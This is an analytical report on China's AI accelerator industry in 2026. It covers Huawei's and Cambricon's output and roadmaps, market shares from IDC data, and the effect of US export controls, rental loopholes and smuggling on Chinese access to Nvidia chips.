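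Large systems also use more electricity, partly because of the network. At the speeds Huawei needs, copper cables can connect at most two neighbouring cabinets, so longer connections have to be optical. Each optical connection needs modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Huawei's next system, the 960 SuperPoD with 4,096 chips, would have needed 48,000 of these modules, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Huawei is replacing them with 5,500 larger units called Hi-ONE, which it says will save more than 550 kilowatts, or over 130 watts per AI chip. If each chip draws between 500 and 1,000 watts, a plausible range for large accelerators, the saving equals 13–27% of the power the chips use.

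Hi-ONE saves power by converting the signals within a few centimetres of the AI chip, so they travel only a short distance through copper. Huawei calls this near-packaged optics. It could have put the optics inside the chip's package, but a fault in them could then ruin an expensive accelerator. According to Huxiu, Huawei's approach also costs almost 40% less.

Huawei says the benefit of large SuperPoDs is that chips spend less time waiting. In its simulation, a cluster of 100,000 chips made up of 4,096-chip SuperPoDs used 2.75 times as much of its peak speed as one made up of ordinary eight-chip servers. Huawei also says communication takes more than 40% of training time on ordinary servers. Removing a 40% delay would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, communication must have taken at least 64% of the time, unless something else improved too. The simulation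 may therefore assume unusually poor performance from the ordinary servers.

### Output and demand in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, containing about 3 million computing dies. That is nearly twice the 1.6 million dies in Bloomberg's report, though the 950's dies are much smaller than the 910C's. The estimated mix of chips also differs greatly from the original plan, with fewer 910Cs than the 600,000 Bloomberg's sources expected and many more of the newer chips.

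To compare total computing power, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. A 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.51, so Huawei's output in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. By the same method, the 2025 plan would have produced the equivalent of about 510,000 if its four-die chip was the 950DT, or about 610,000 if that chip was twice as powerful as a 910C. Huawei would therefore exceed the plan by 40% to 70%. It would still be far behind Nvidia, whose output Epoch AI estimates at 23 million H100-equivalents.

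These figures are forecasts that depend partly on Huawei's own targets. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's planned shipments. Capacity, a trade publication, gives the same target for Huawei's new inference chip and says that broader deliveries would begin in the second half of the year. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report, but that report also describes Huawei's expected shipments. If production of the 950PR went badly in the second half, all these figures would be too high.

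Huawei has disclosed little about its output. It had deployed more than 300 of its 910C SuperPoDs by September 2025 and over 1,000 a year later, according to 财经网. If all were full size, they would contain about 384,000 chips, of which up to 270,000 were added during the year. Many customers may have bought smaller versions, and others buy ordinary servers, so the number of SuperPoDs cannot confirm or rule out production of 600,000 910Cs a year. Sources also differ on which chips the systems contain. 董静 attributes the 1,000 deployments to the newer 950 SuperPoD, while AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 systems to over 370 customers without giving a breakdown. The 910C is more likely, because 财经网's account of the speech names it and lists the 950 systems separately.

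At a press briefing in September 2026, Xu said that Huawei was selling as many Ascend chips as it could make, and that future growth depended more on supply than on promotion. According to Huxiu, he expected the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's perhaps later. Huawei was prioritizing Chinese customers and exporting only small quantities. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, calls this a candid admission that supply cannot keep up.

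A few large customers could take much of what Huawei makes. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huxiu reports that leading Chinese laboratories now need clusters of around 200,000 chips to train their largest models. Huawei's expected 2026 production of 950DTs would not fill two such clusters.

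### The roadmap for 2027 and beyond

Huawei announced at its annual conference on 17 September 2026 that it plans to release the next-generation 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected with 4-bit numbers. If the expected speed was the 4 petaflops in the 2025 roadmap, the chip will reach 8 petaflops, or 59% of a B300's speed.

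The new dates also affect Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's advantage per chip would reach 17.5 times in 2027. That forecast compares Rubin with the 950, apparently because Huawei had not planned to release the 960 until the end of that year. Against a 960 with 4 petaflops, Rubin's advantage would be about nine times. Huawei has a reasonable record on release dates so far. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, and DeepSeek was using the 950DT to serve customers by 1 December.

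Huawei's largest systems have shrunk, however. In 2025, Xu announced a 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips and 30,000 petaflops of 8-bit computing power. The version that Huawei presented in September 2026 has at most 4,096 chips and 8,000 petaflops. That is as much computing power as the 950 SuperPoD planned for late 2026, but the air-cooled version won't be available until the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one until the fourth. Huawei can still join many SuperPoDs into a cluster of up to a million chips, though communication between SuperPoDs is slower than within one.

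Advances in manufacturing will do little to make Ascend chips faster in the next few years. SMIC makes both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process, and Epoch AI expects the N+4 process, the likely choice for the 970, to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the planned improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which increase the risk of expensive failures.

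Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of logic, a technique called LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, for which it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre and 41% lower power use. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and produce little heat. If 70% of small dies work, 49% of randomly matched pairs will consist of two working dies. For dies of 800 square millimetres with the same defect rate per square millimetre, less than 2% of pairs would. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with this technique until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack denser dies.

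Memory could limit production well before then. CXMT may go from starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 to 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. But each 960 also needs more memory. The 960 SuperPoD has up to one petabyte of HBM, or about 244 gigabytes per chip, two and a half times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely only on Chinese HBM, its output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

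## Cambricon's plan and the Chinese AI chip market in 2026

Cambricon, a much smaller designer of AI accelerators than Huawei, also competes for SMIC's production lines. It planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. Its accounts and the available market data suggest it will deliver less than half that number.

### The company and its chips

The brothers Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji founded Cambricon in 2016 as a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Smith's *‘The Nvidia of China’ says revenue spiked 14X last quarter* (2025). The company listed in Shanghai in 2020, lost money every year through 2023 and made its first quarterly profit in late 2024. ByteDance accounts for more than half of its orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon's other customers include Alibaba,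 Tencent and Baidu. Alibaba and Baidu also compete with it through their own chip designers, T-Head and Kunlunxin.

The US government put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, and the company's main accelerators, the Siyuan series, have since come from a different manufacturer. TSMC made the Siyuan 290, launched in 2021, on a 7-nanometre process. The Siyuan 590, which went into volume production in the third quarter of 2024, is probably made on SMIC's N+2 process, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). TrendForce estimates that the 590 is only 15–20% faster than the 290 because the manufacturing process had not improved by a full generation. The next chip, the Siyuan 690, was still in testing in December 2025, and TrendForce thought mass production might slip to the second half of 2026.

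### The plan for 500,000 accelerators

Bloomberg reported the plan on 4 December 2025, citing unnamed sources. Up to 300,000 of the 500,000 accelerators would be Siyuan 590s and 690s, and the rest would be less advanced models.

Cambricon's planned output is 3.5 times the 142,000 accelerators that Goldman Sachs expected it to make in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The market research firm IDC put the company's 2025 shipments at about 116,000, which would make the increase 4.3-fold. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because Goldman Sachs forecast production while IDC counted shipments, and chips made in December may ship in January.

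Cambricon's shipments rose more than tenfold in 2025, from just over 10,000 accelerators in 2024, which was faster than the growth it planned for 2026. But six weeks before Bloomberg's report, analysts expected much less for 2026. Smith cites a view that Cambricon could deliver 80,000 accelerators in the rest of 2025 and perhaps double that in 2026, or about 160,000.

### Why the yield matters

Bloomberg also reported that only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies work. The number of usable dies is:

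working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Doubling the yield therefore halves the number of wafers Cambricon needs. It also halves the manufacturing cost of each working die, since SMIC has to process the whole wafer no matter how many of its dies work.

Cambricon has not published the size of its dies, but Huawei's 910C die, at about 665 square millimetres, is a reasonable substitute. Epoch AI's figures imply a defect rate for SMIC that would give a 20% yield for a die of about 620 square millimetres. The table shows how many wafers 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s would take if each chip had one die, either the size of the 910C's or about 850 square millimetres, which is roughly the largest that manufacturers can make.

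| Die area | Dies per wafer | Working dies at 20% yield | Wafers needed at 20% | Wafers needed at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 80 | 16 | 18,750 | 9,375 |
| 850 mm² | 60 | 12 | 25,000 | 12,500 |

If the 690 has two large dies, as many recent accelerators do, Cambricon would need twice as many wafers to make the same number of chips. It might need somewhat fewer in practice, because it could sell some partly faulty dies as slower products.

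TrendForce doubted that SMIC could make enough chips for Cambricon's plan. It named seven designers that rely on SMIC's N+2 process for their best chips: Cambricon, Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Kunlunxin. It also said SMIC has little room to expand, because export controls limit its imports of equipment and spare parts, and switching to Chinese tools makes its production lines less stable. If so, any large increase for Cambricon would mean fewer chips for another customer, and Huawei also wanted to expand in the same year.

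However, even 25,000 wafers would be 3.5% of the 720,000 advanced wafers that SemiAnalysis's forecast implies for SMIC in 2026. If so, SMIC could supply both companies if it chose to. TrendForce's doubt is stronger if SMIC's advanced capacity is really much lower, and SMIC does not publish that capacity.

TrendForce also gives a yield of around 20%, but for SMIC's newer N+3 and N+4 processes. It describes N+2 as the most stable Chinese process and the one with the best yield. Both accounts can be true if Bloomberg's sources meant only very large dies.

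The shortage of high-bandwidth memory affects Cambricon too, and Tom's Hardware warned that some of its finished dies could sit idle until memory arrived.

### What the 2026 results show

Cambricon's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, 107% more than a year earlier, and its net profit rose by 131% to 3.71 billion. Revenue was about 2.88 billion yuan in the first quarter, 3.11 billion in the second and 3.53 billion in the third. Quarterly revenue growth rose from about 8% in the second quarter to 13.5% in the third, while quarterly profit growth fell from 28% to 8%. The China Securities Journal article *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) describes quarterly growth as slowing, which is true of profit but not revenue.

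These are good results for a company that was losing money two years earlier, but they do not look like a tripling of output. Cambricon's quarterly accounts do not include the number of accelerators sold, so any estimate needs an average price. If Cambricon had delivered 375,000 accelerators by September, three quarters of its target, each would have brought in only about 25,000 yuan (less than US$4,000), which would be very cheap for a data-centre accelerator.

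IDC's market data give a more direct estimate. IDC put Cambricon's share at 5% of accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which is about 100,000. Revenue for those six months was about 6 billion yuan, so the average price was about 60,000 yuan if nearly all of the revenue came from accelerators. At the same price, the third quarter's revenue would represent another 59,000:

9.53 billion yuan ÷ 60,000 yuan ≈ 160,000 accelerators in nine months

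IDC rounds the share to a whole percent, so the result could be from about 145,000 to 175,000. To reach 500,000 by the end of the year, Cambricon would have to deliver roughly 340,000 in the fourth quarter, almost six times as many as in the third. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the total for 2026 would be about 220,000.

Revenue can be a misleading guide to shipments. Hygon, which also sells ordinary server processors, had revenue of 14.96 billion yuan in the same nine months, far more than Cambricon, but only 3% of the accelerator market in IDC's figures. Cambricon's average price may also have changed, especially if it began selling the more expensive 690 or passed on higher memory costs. These uncertainties could move the estimate by tens of thousands of accelerators, but are unlikely to explain a gap of 340,000.

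### What the inventory can and cannot show

Cambricon has meanwhile bought far more than it has sold. The table shows some of its balances in billions of yuan.

| | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4.94 | 11.66 |
| Advance payments to suppliers | 0.74 | 3.04 |
| Notes payable (promises to pay suppliers later) | 0.35 | 4.97 |
| Other debts to suppliers | 0.77 | 1.83 |
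| Advance payments from customers | under 0.01 | 0.14 |

Much of the increase came in the third quarter, when inventory rose by 41%. The inventory would also cover at least two years of sales at the pace of the first nine months. This estimate comes from subtracting pre-tax profit, research and write-downs from the nine months' revenue and other gains, which leaves about 4.3 billion yuan for all other costs, including the cost of the chips sold.

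A company that expected to expand quickly would build up such a stock, so the inventory is evidence that Cambricon took its plan seriously. 中国证券报 interprets the purchases as an effort to lock in suppliers' capacity. Shanxi Securities, a Chinese brokerage, similarly argued that buying early helps Cambricon deliver on time while memory chips are scarce, according to *寒武纪前三季度净利37.15亿元，经营现金流仅2.28亿元，存货116.65亿元激增136%* (2026), an analysis by the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

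But the inventory total combines everything from raw materials to finished accelerators. Cambricon could have 400,000 accelerators almost ready to ship, or plenty of memory but too few working dies to go with it. Under usual accounting rules, inventory can also include products delivered to customers who have not yet formally accepted them.

Cambricon recorded impairment losses of 502 million yuan in the nine months, up from 87 million a year earlier, mostly because materials it had stockpiled were getting older. Some of its parts are evidently going unused for a long time. A supply bottleneck could explain this if another part is missing, but so could Cambricon buying too much or buying parts for older products.

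The stockpile also carries a financial risk. Customers have paid very little in advance, so Cambricon bears most of the loss if they buy less than it expects. It owed suppliers 6.8 billion yuan at the end of September. Cambricon's third-quarter report lists 0.56 billion yuan in cash and 3.81 billion in short-term financial investments, so the company will need to sell much of its inventory to pay its suppliers.

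### Market shares in the first half of 2026

Companies shipped about 2.008 million data-centre accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Chi and Xu. They do not name their source for the total, but it matches figures from an IDC report that Reuters obtained. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives IDC's unit counts for Nvidia and Huawei and IDC's percentages for four smaller suppliers. The other unit figures below are calculated from the total.

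| Supplier | Share | Accelerators shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

The five named Chinese companies together have 47% of the market. IDC tracks 11 Chinese makers, so some of the "others" are Chinese, and the full Chinese share is between 47% and 66%. That range fits the headline of Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

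Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before US export controls shut it out, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 44% fewer accelerators to China than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese makers grew.

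Huawei's 572,000 first-half accelerators are 38% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. To reach that number, Huawei would have to make over 900,000 in the second half, unless it built up a large stock in the first. This is possible, because it planned broader deliveries of the 950PR for those months, but it would be a large increase.

TrendForce forecasts a much smaller foreign share for the whole of 2026. According to Deng, it expects Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to have 21% of China's AI server market, down from 34% in 2025, with Chinese chip suppliers at 56% and chips designed by Chinese internet companies at 23%. If TrendForce and IDC measured the same thing and shipments were equal in both halves of the year, Nvidia's share would have to fall from 34% in the first half to 8% or less in the second. More likely, they count differently, since TrendForce's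 forecast is for servers and IDC's figure is for accelerators.

### Whether Huawei outsells Nvidia

In September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China. He added that Nvidia's share was hard to measure and that he was relying on data available to Huawei, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cites The Register and a Huawei press release.

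IDC's figures contradict this for the first half of the year, when Nvidia shipped 106,000 more accelerators than Huawei. But Xu spoke three months after that period ended, and Huawei could well have moved ahead in the third quarter, since its shipments were rising quickly while Nvidia's were falling. Xu might also have meant revenue, or have counted only the chips that Nvidia officially sells in China. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200 and B300.

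Huawei is far ahead of Cambricon in revenue. The Financial Times estimated that Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach US$12 billion in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Cambricon's nine-month revenue was about US$1.4 billion.

### Units are not computing power

Counting accelerators gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. This matters a lot for Nvidia, whose chips for China vary widely in performance. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules, has a peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's. The H200 has the same peak as the H100. Huawei's chips vary less, from 51% of the H100's peak for the 950PR to 77% for the 910C.

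The table converts the shipments for the first half of 2026 into H100-equivalents, assuming in each row that the company shipped only one kind of chip.

| Supplier and assumed chip | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all H20 | 678,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia, all H200 | 678,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei, all 950PR | 572,000 | 290,000 |
| Huawei, all 910C | 572,000 | 440,000 |

IDC's shares don't show which company supplied more of China's new computing power. Depending on the mix of chips, Huawei could have supplied more than four times as much as Nvidia, or less than half as much. If Nvidia's total includes many B200s or B300s, Nvidia would be further ahead than any row shows.

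A chip's value also depends on how fast it can read memory, as well as on its peak speed. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but can read 4 terabytes of memory per second, compared with 3.2 for the 910C and 1.6 for the 950PR. It is therefore much better at generating answers than one would expect from its arithmetic speed, and a company that mainly runs finished models might reasonably prefer it to either Huawei chip.

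China's total computing power for AI gives a rough idea of how powerful its average new accelerator is. Chi and Xu report that the total reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% from a year earlier. That is an increase of about 1,540 exaflops, or 1.54 million petaflops. If companies shipped about 4 million accelerators over those 12 months, twice the number for the first half of 2026, each added about 0.39 petaflops on average. That is about 40% of an H100, assuming that the national figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic and that operators had installed most of the chips. Operators often take months to install new chips, so the true average is probably somewhat higher.

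## US export controls and China's access to Nvidia chips

Nvidia was still the largest supplier of AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, although the US government had restricted exports of its best chips there since October 2022. The US has changed the rules on which chips Nvidia may sell in China several times, and the Chinese government has at times told companies not to buy the permitted ones. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and smugglers bring some into China. Some people think the controls gave Huawei a market it would not otherwise have had, while others think they keep Chinese developers short of computing power.

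### What the rules measure

The October 2022 rules set two limits for AI chips, one on arithmetic speed and one on how fast a chip can exchange data with others. Later rules call the measure of speed total processing performance (TPP). It takes account of how long the numbers are:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip needed a US export licence only if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800 and its connections to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with connections slowed to below the limit, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

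The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of how fast it could communicate with other chips, and for many slower chips. It also used TPP divided by die area to catch small chips that a buyer could combine into a fast system.

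Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside the new limits. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, below the 2,400 at which a stricter test began. Its TPP per square millimetre is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip of that speed. The thresholds did not count memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could pair the H20's slow arithmetic with fast memory.

### Two governments, two sets of restrictions

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as leverage in the tariff dispute with China. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

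China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. According to press reports, officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told large internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. Reports in November said the government had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.

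Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the administration began reviewing applications individually in January, subject to security conditions. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

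On 14 January 2026, the day Zhipu released GLM-Image, witnesses and lawmakers at a House of Representatives hearing urged the administration to reverse the H200 decision. That week, according to press reports, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. It was unclear whether Beijing meant this as a lasting ban or a bargaining position in trade talks.

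### How many H200s arrived

No H200s arrived in China at first. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing was one obstacle, but the department had not yet approved any sales either, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Chinese companies still had not bought any (asiae.co.kr's *US Commerce Secretary*).

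The department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few".

Sales then grew quickly. In late August Nvidia said that H200 sales to China had made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, which means less than US$890 million. 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China US$2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was still only about 2% of its US$107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Kessler's description was therefore fair in July but does not describe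 the whole year well.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. 第一财经 reported in a headline on 29 November that he had returned to Nvidia, so the company's position may change again.

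At an assumed price of US$25,000 to US$30,000 per chip, US$2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s. Limited sales in one quarter would then have added about a tenth as much computing power as Huawei is expected to add in 2026.

The US licences would have allowed far more, up to 100,000 H200s per company according to 快科技. Ten companies could have bought a million, which together would have had more computing power than Huawei's expected output for the year.

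IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026. Almost none of them can have been licensed H200s, because licensed H200 shipments had barely begun by mid-July. They may have been H20s, weaker products, chips that entered without a licence, or a mixture. Any estimate that treats most of them as H200s implies smuggling on a huge scale.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

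A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. BIS guidance from 2026 confirmed that US rules already required companies headquartered in China to have a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, could buy the chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet.

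BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million for each data centre or group of linked data centres. In H200s, that is:

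12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Only about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s would reach the threshold. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would have been at 2.7 times the threshold. A company could still repeat that run on 758 H200s in about five months, so the rule allows training on the scale of 2024, but it makes training a leading 2026 model on rented chips much harder.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, so some of this business may continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, which should help ByteDance. But the same chips can train language models, so data centres will have to check how their customers use them.

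Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The total computing that Chinese companies rent abroad is hard to estimate because the contracts are private. The disputed case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, gives an idea of the possible scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of US$12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On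 China* (2026).

US$12 billion would buy 300,000 B300s at US$40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumed. They would have roughly as much 16-bit computing power as 700,000 H100s, which is not far below Huawei's expected output for 2026. This is an upper limit, because the deals probably included older chips, servers and networking equipment, and it is not known how much of the computing power went to Chinese users.

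### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000.

Court cases suggest that a single diversion scheme can be large. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written statement for the July hearing, Kessler (2026) mentions an indictment of three people over what he describes as a scheme worth several billion dollars to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Even US$2 billion would buy 50,000 chips at US$40,000 each, more than half the number Nvidia probably sold legally to China in its best quarter of H200 sales.

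Kessler also told the committee that his enforcement unit, which had 299 positions, had more cases and leads than it could handle. He had a reason to stress the problem, since he was asking Congress to more than double the unit's budget. But only 25 of its officials were stationed abroad, which is very few for a worldwide trade.

### The argument that the controls helped Huawei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known critic of the controls. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but the strength of his argument depends on whether Chinese companies turned to Huawei because they could not buy enough from Nvidia, and whether their business gave Huawei money and experience that it can keep even if the United States later relaxes the rules.

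Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from nearly all of it to about a third, which is good evidence for the first assumption. Being on the Entity List gave Zhipu a particularly strong reason to work with Huawei on GLM-Image.

The experience shows in the faster MindSpore, DeepSeek's Ascend code and the design of China Telecom's model. Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said in a November interview that his company considers different chips from the start when it designs a model (汤, 2026, *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*). Much of this work would have been hard to justify if every laboratory could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

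The best reply is that Huawei already sells every Ascend chip it can make, so more demand cannot raise its output much in the short run. Manufacturing and memory limit that output, and other US controls restrict both. The largest Chinese training runs could also depend as much on stockpiled foreign parts and gaps in the controls as on Chinese factories.

Strong demand can still help Huawei later by raising prices and funding new factories, but it takes years for that investment to produce more chips.

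### The argument that the controls keep China short of computing power

Supporters of the controls think that computing power is one of the main limits on Chinese AI, and that China cannot soon make up for the loss of Nvidia chips. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the January hearing that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank whose China programme he chairs, argued in July that even limited sales would close an important gap in the quality of chips available to Chinese companies (FDD, 2026). Feith (2026), a former US official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that export controls were important for preserving US technological,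 economic and security advantages.

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence for this side. MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December 2026. Three days later, Yan gave it 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, according to Chi and Xu in the Global Times. The newspaper is state-run and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of US sanctions.

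MiniMax (2026) also describes "persistent compute constraints" in its technical account of M4. It names memory as a primary limit and cites China's relatively small supply of HBM. The company therefore designed M4 to store its intermediate results in a quarter of the memory per token that the previous version needed. When M4 generates text, it keeps most of these results on solid-state drives and only the most-used parts in HBM. It works out which results it will need two layers in advance, so the slow drives do not delay the calculation.

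MiniMax reports that M4 on the Ascend 950DT achieves three times the throughput of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300. Both the model and the chip differ in this comparison, so it is stronger evidence about M4's design than about Huawei's hardware. According to MiniMax, the 950DT has only 13% of the GB300's computing power and half its memory. An efficient model can compensate for a weaker chip when generating answers, but the same model would presumably run even faster on the GB300.

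Yan's complaint does not prove that US controls caused the shortage. *MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (刘, 2026) reports from the same event that MiniMax had also lacked a good enough architecture, a large reinforcement-learning system and enough high-quality data when it began designing M4 a year earlier. Money may also have been a limit, because the company's shares had fallen 88% from their peak, which makes it harder to raise funds for chips. AI chips are also scarce worldwide.

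Even so, the controls almost certainly made MiniMax's shortage worse. A company that can buy from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei has more ways to get chips than one that depends on licences and Huawei's limited output. US rules also directly contribute to the scarcity of HBM in China.

Critics of the controls can point out that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite them. 汤 cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that private AI investment in 2025 was US$285.9 billion in the United States and US$12.4 billion in China. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 on Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and the best Chinese model was rated 1,464. By the usual rating formula, the Chinese model would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Yan said in the November interview that constraints had made his team better engineers and researchers.

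That is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Private investment excludes state money and much of what large companies spend from their own profits, so the real gap in resources is probably smaller than 23 to 1. Users' votes on everyday questions may also miss differences on the hardest tasks. American laboratories can copy the efficient designs that Chinese companies publish and run them on more chips. A chip shortage can make engineers more inventive but still leave them with a worse model than they would have built with more computing power.

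### The effect of Beijing's purchasing pressure

The effect of the US controls is hard to isolate because Beijing was also pushing companies towards domestic chips. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington agreed to allow them, and obstructed the H200 just as Washington was moving to allow its export. Nvidia would probably have lost some of its Chinese market even under looser US rules. This weakens Huang's argument that selling more chips would keep China reliant on American technology, because Beijing could accept the chips it needs now and still replace them later.

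Beijing's pressure also made part of the shortage its own choice. Chinese companies received far fewer H200s than the reported licence ceilings allowed, though it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to Beijing and how much to US conditions and delays. Companies evidently still wanted Nvidia hardware, since they bought US$2.4 billion of chips in one quarter when some shipments got through.

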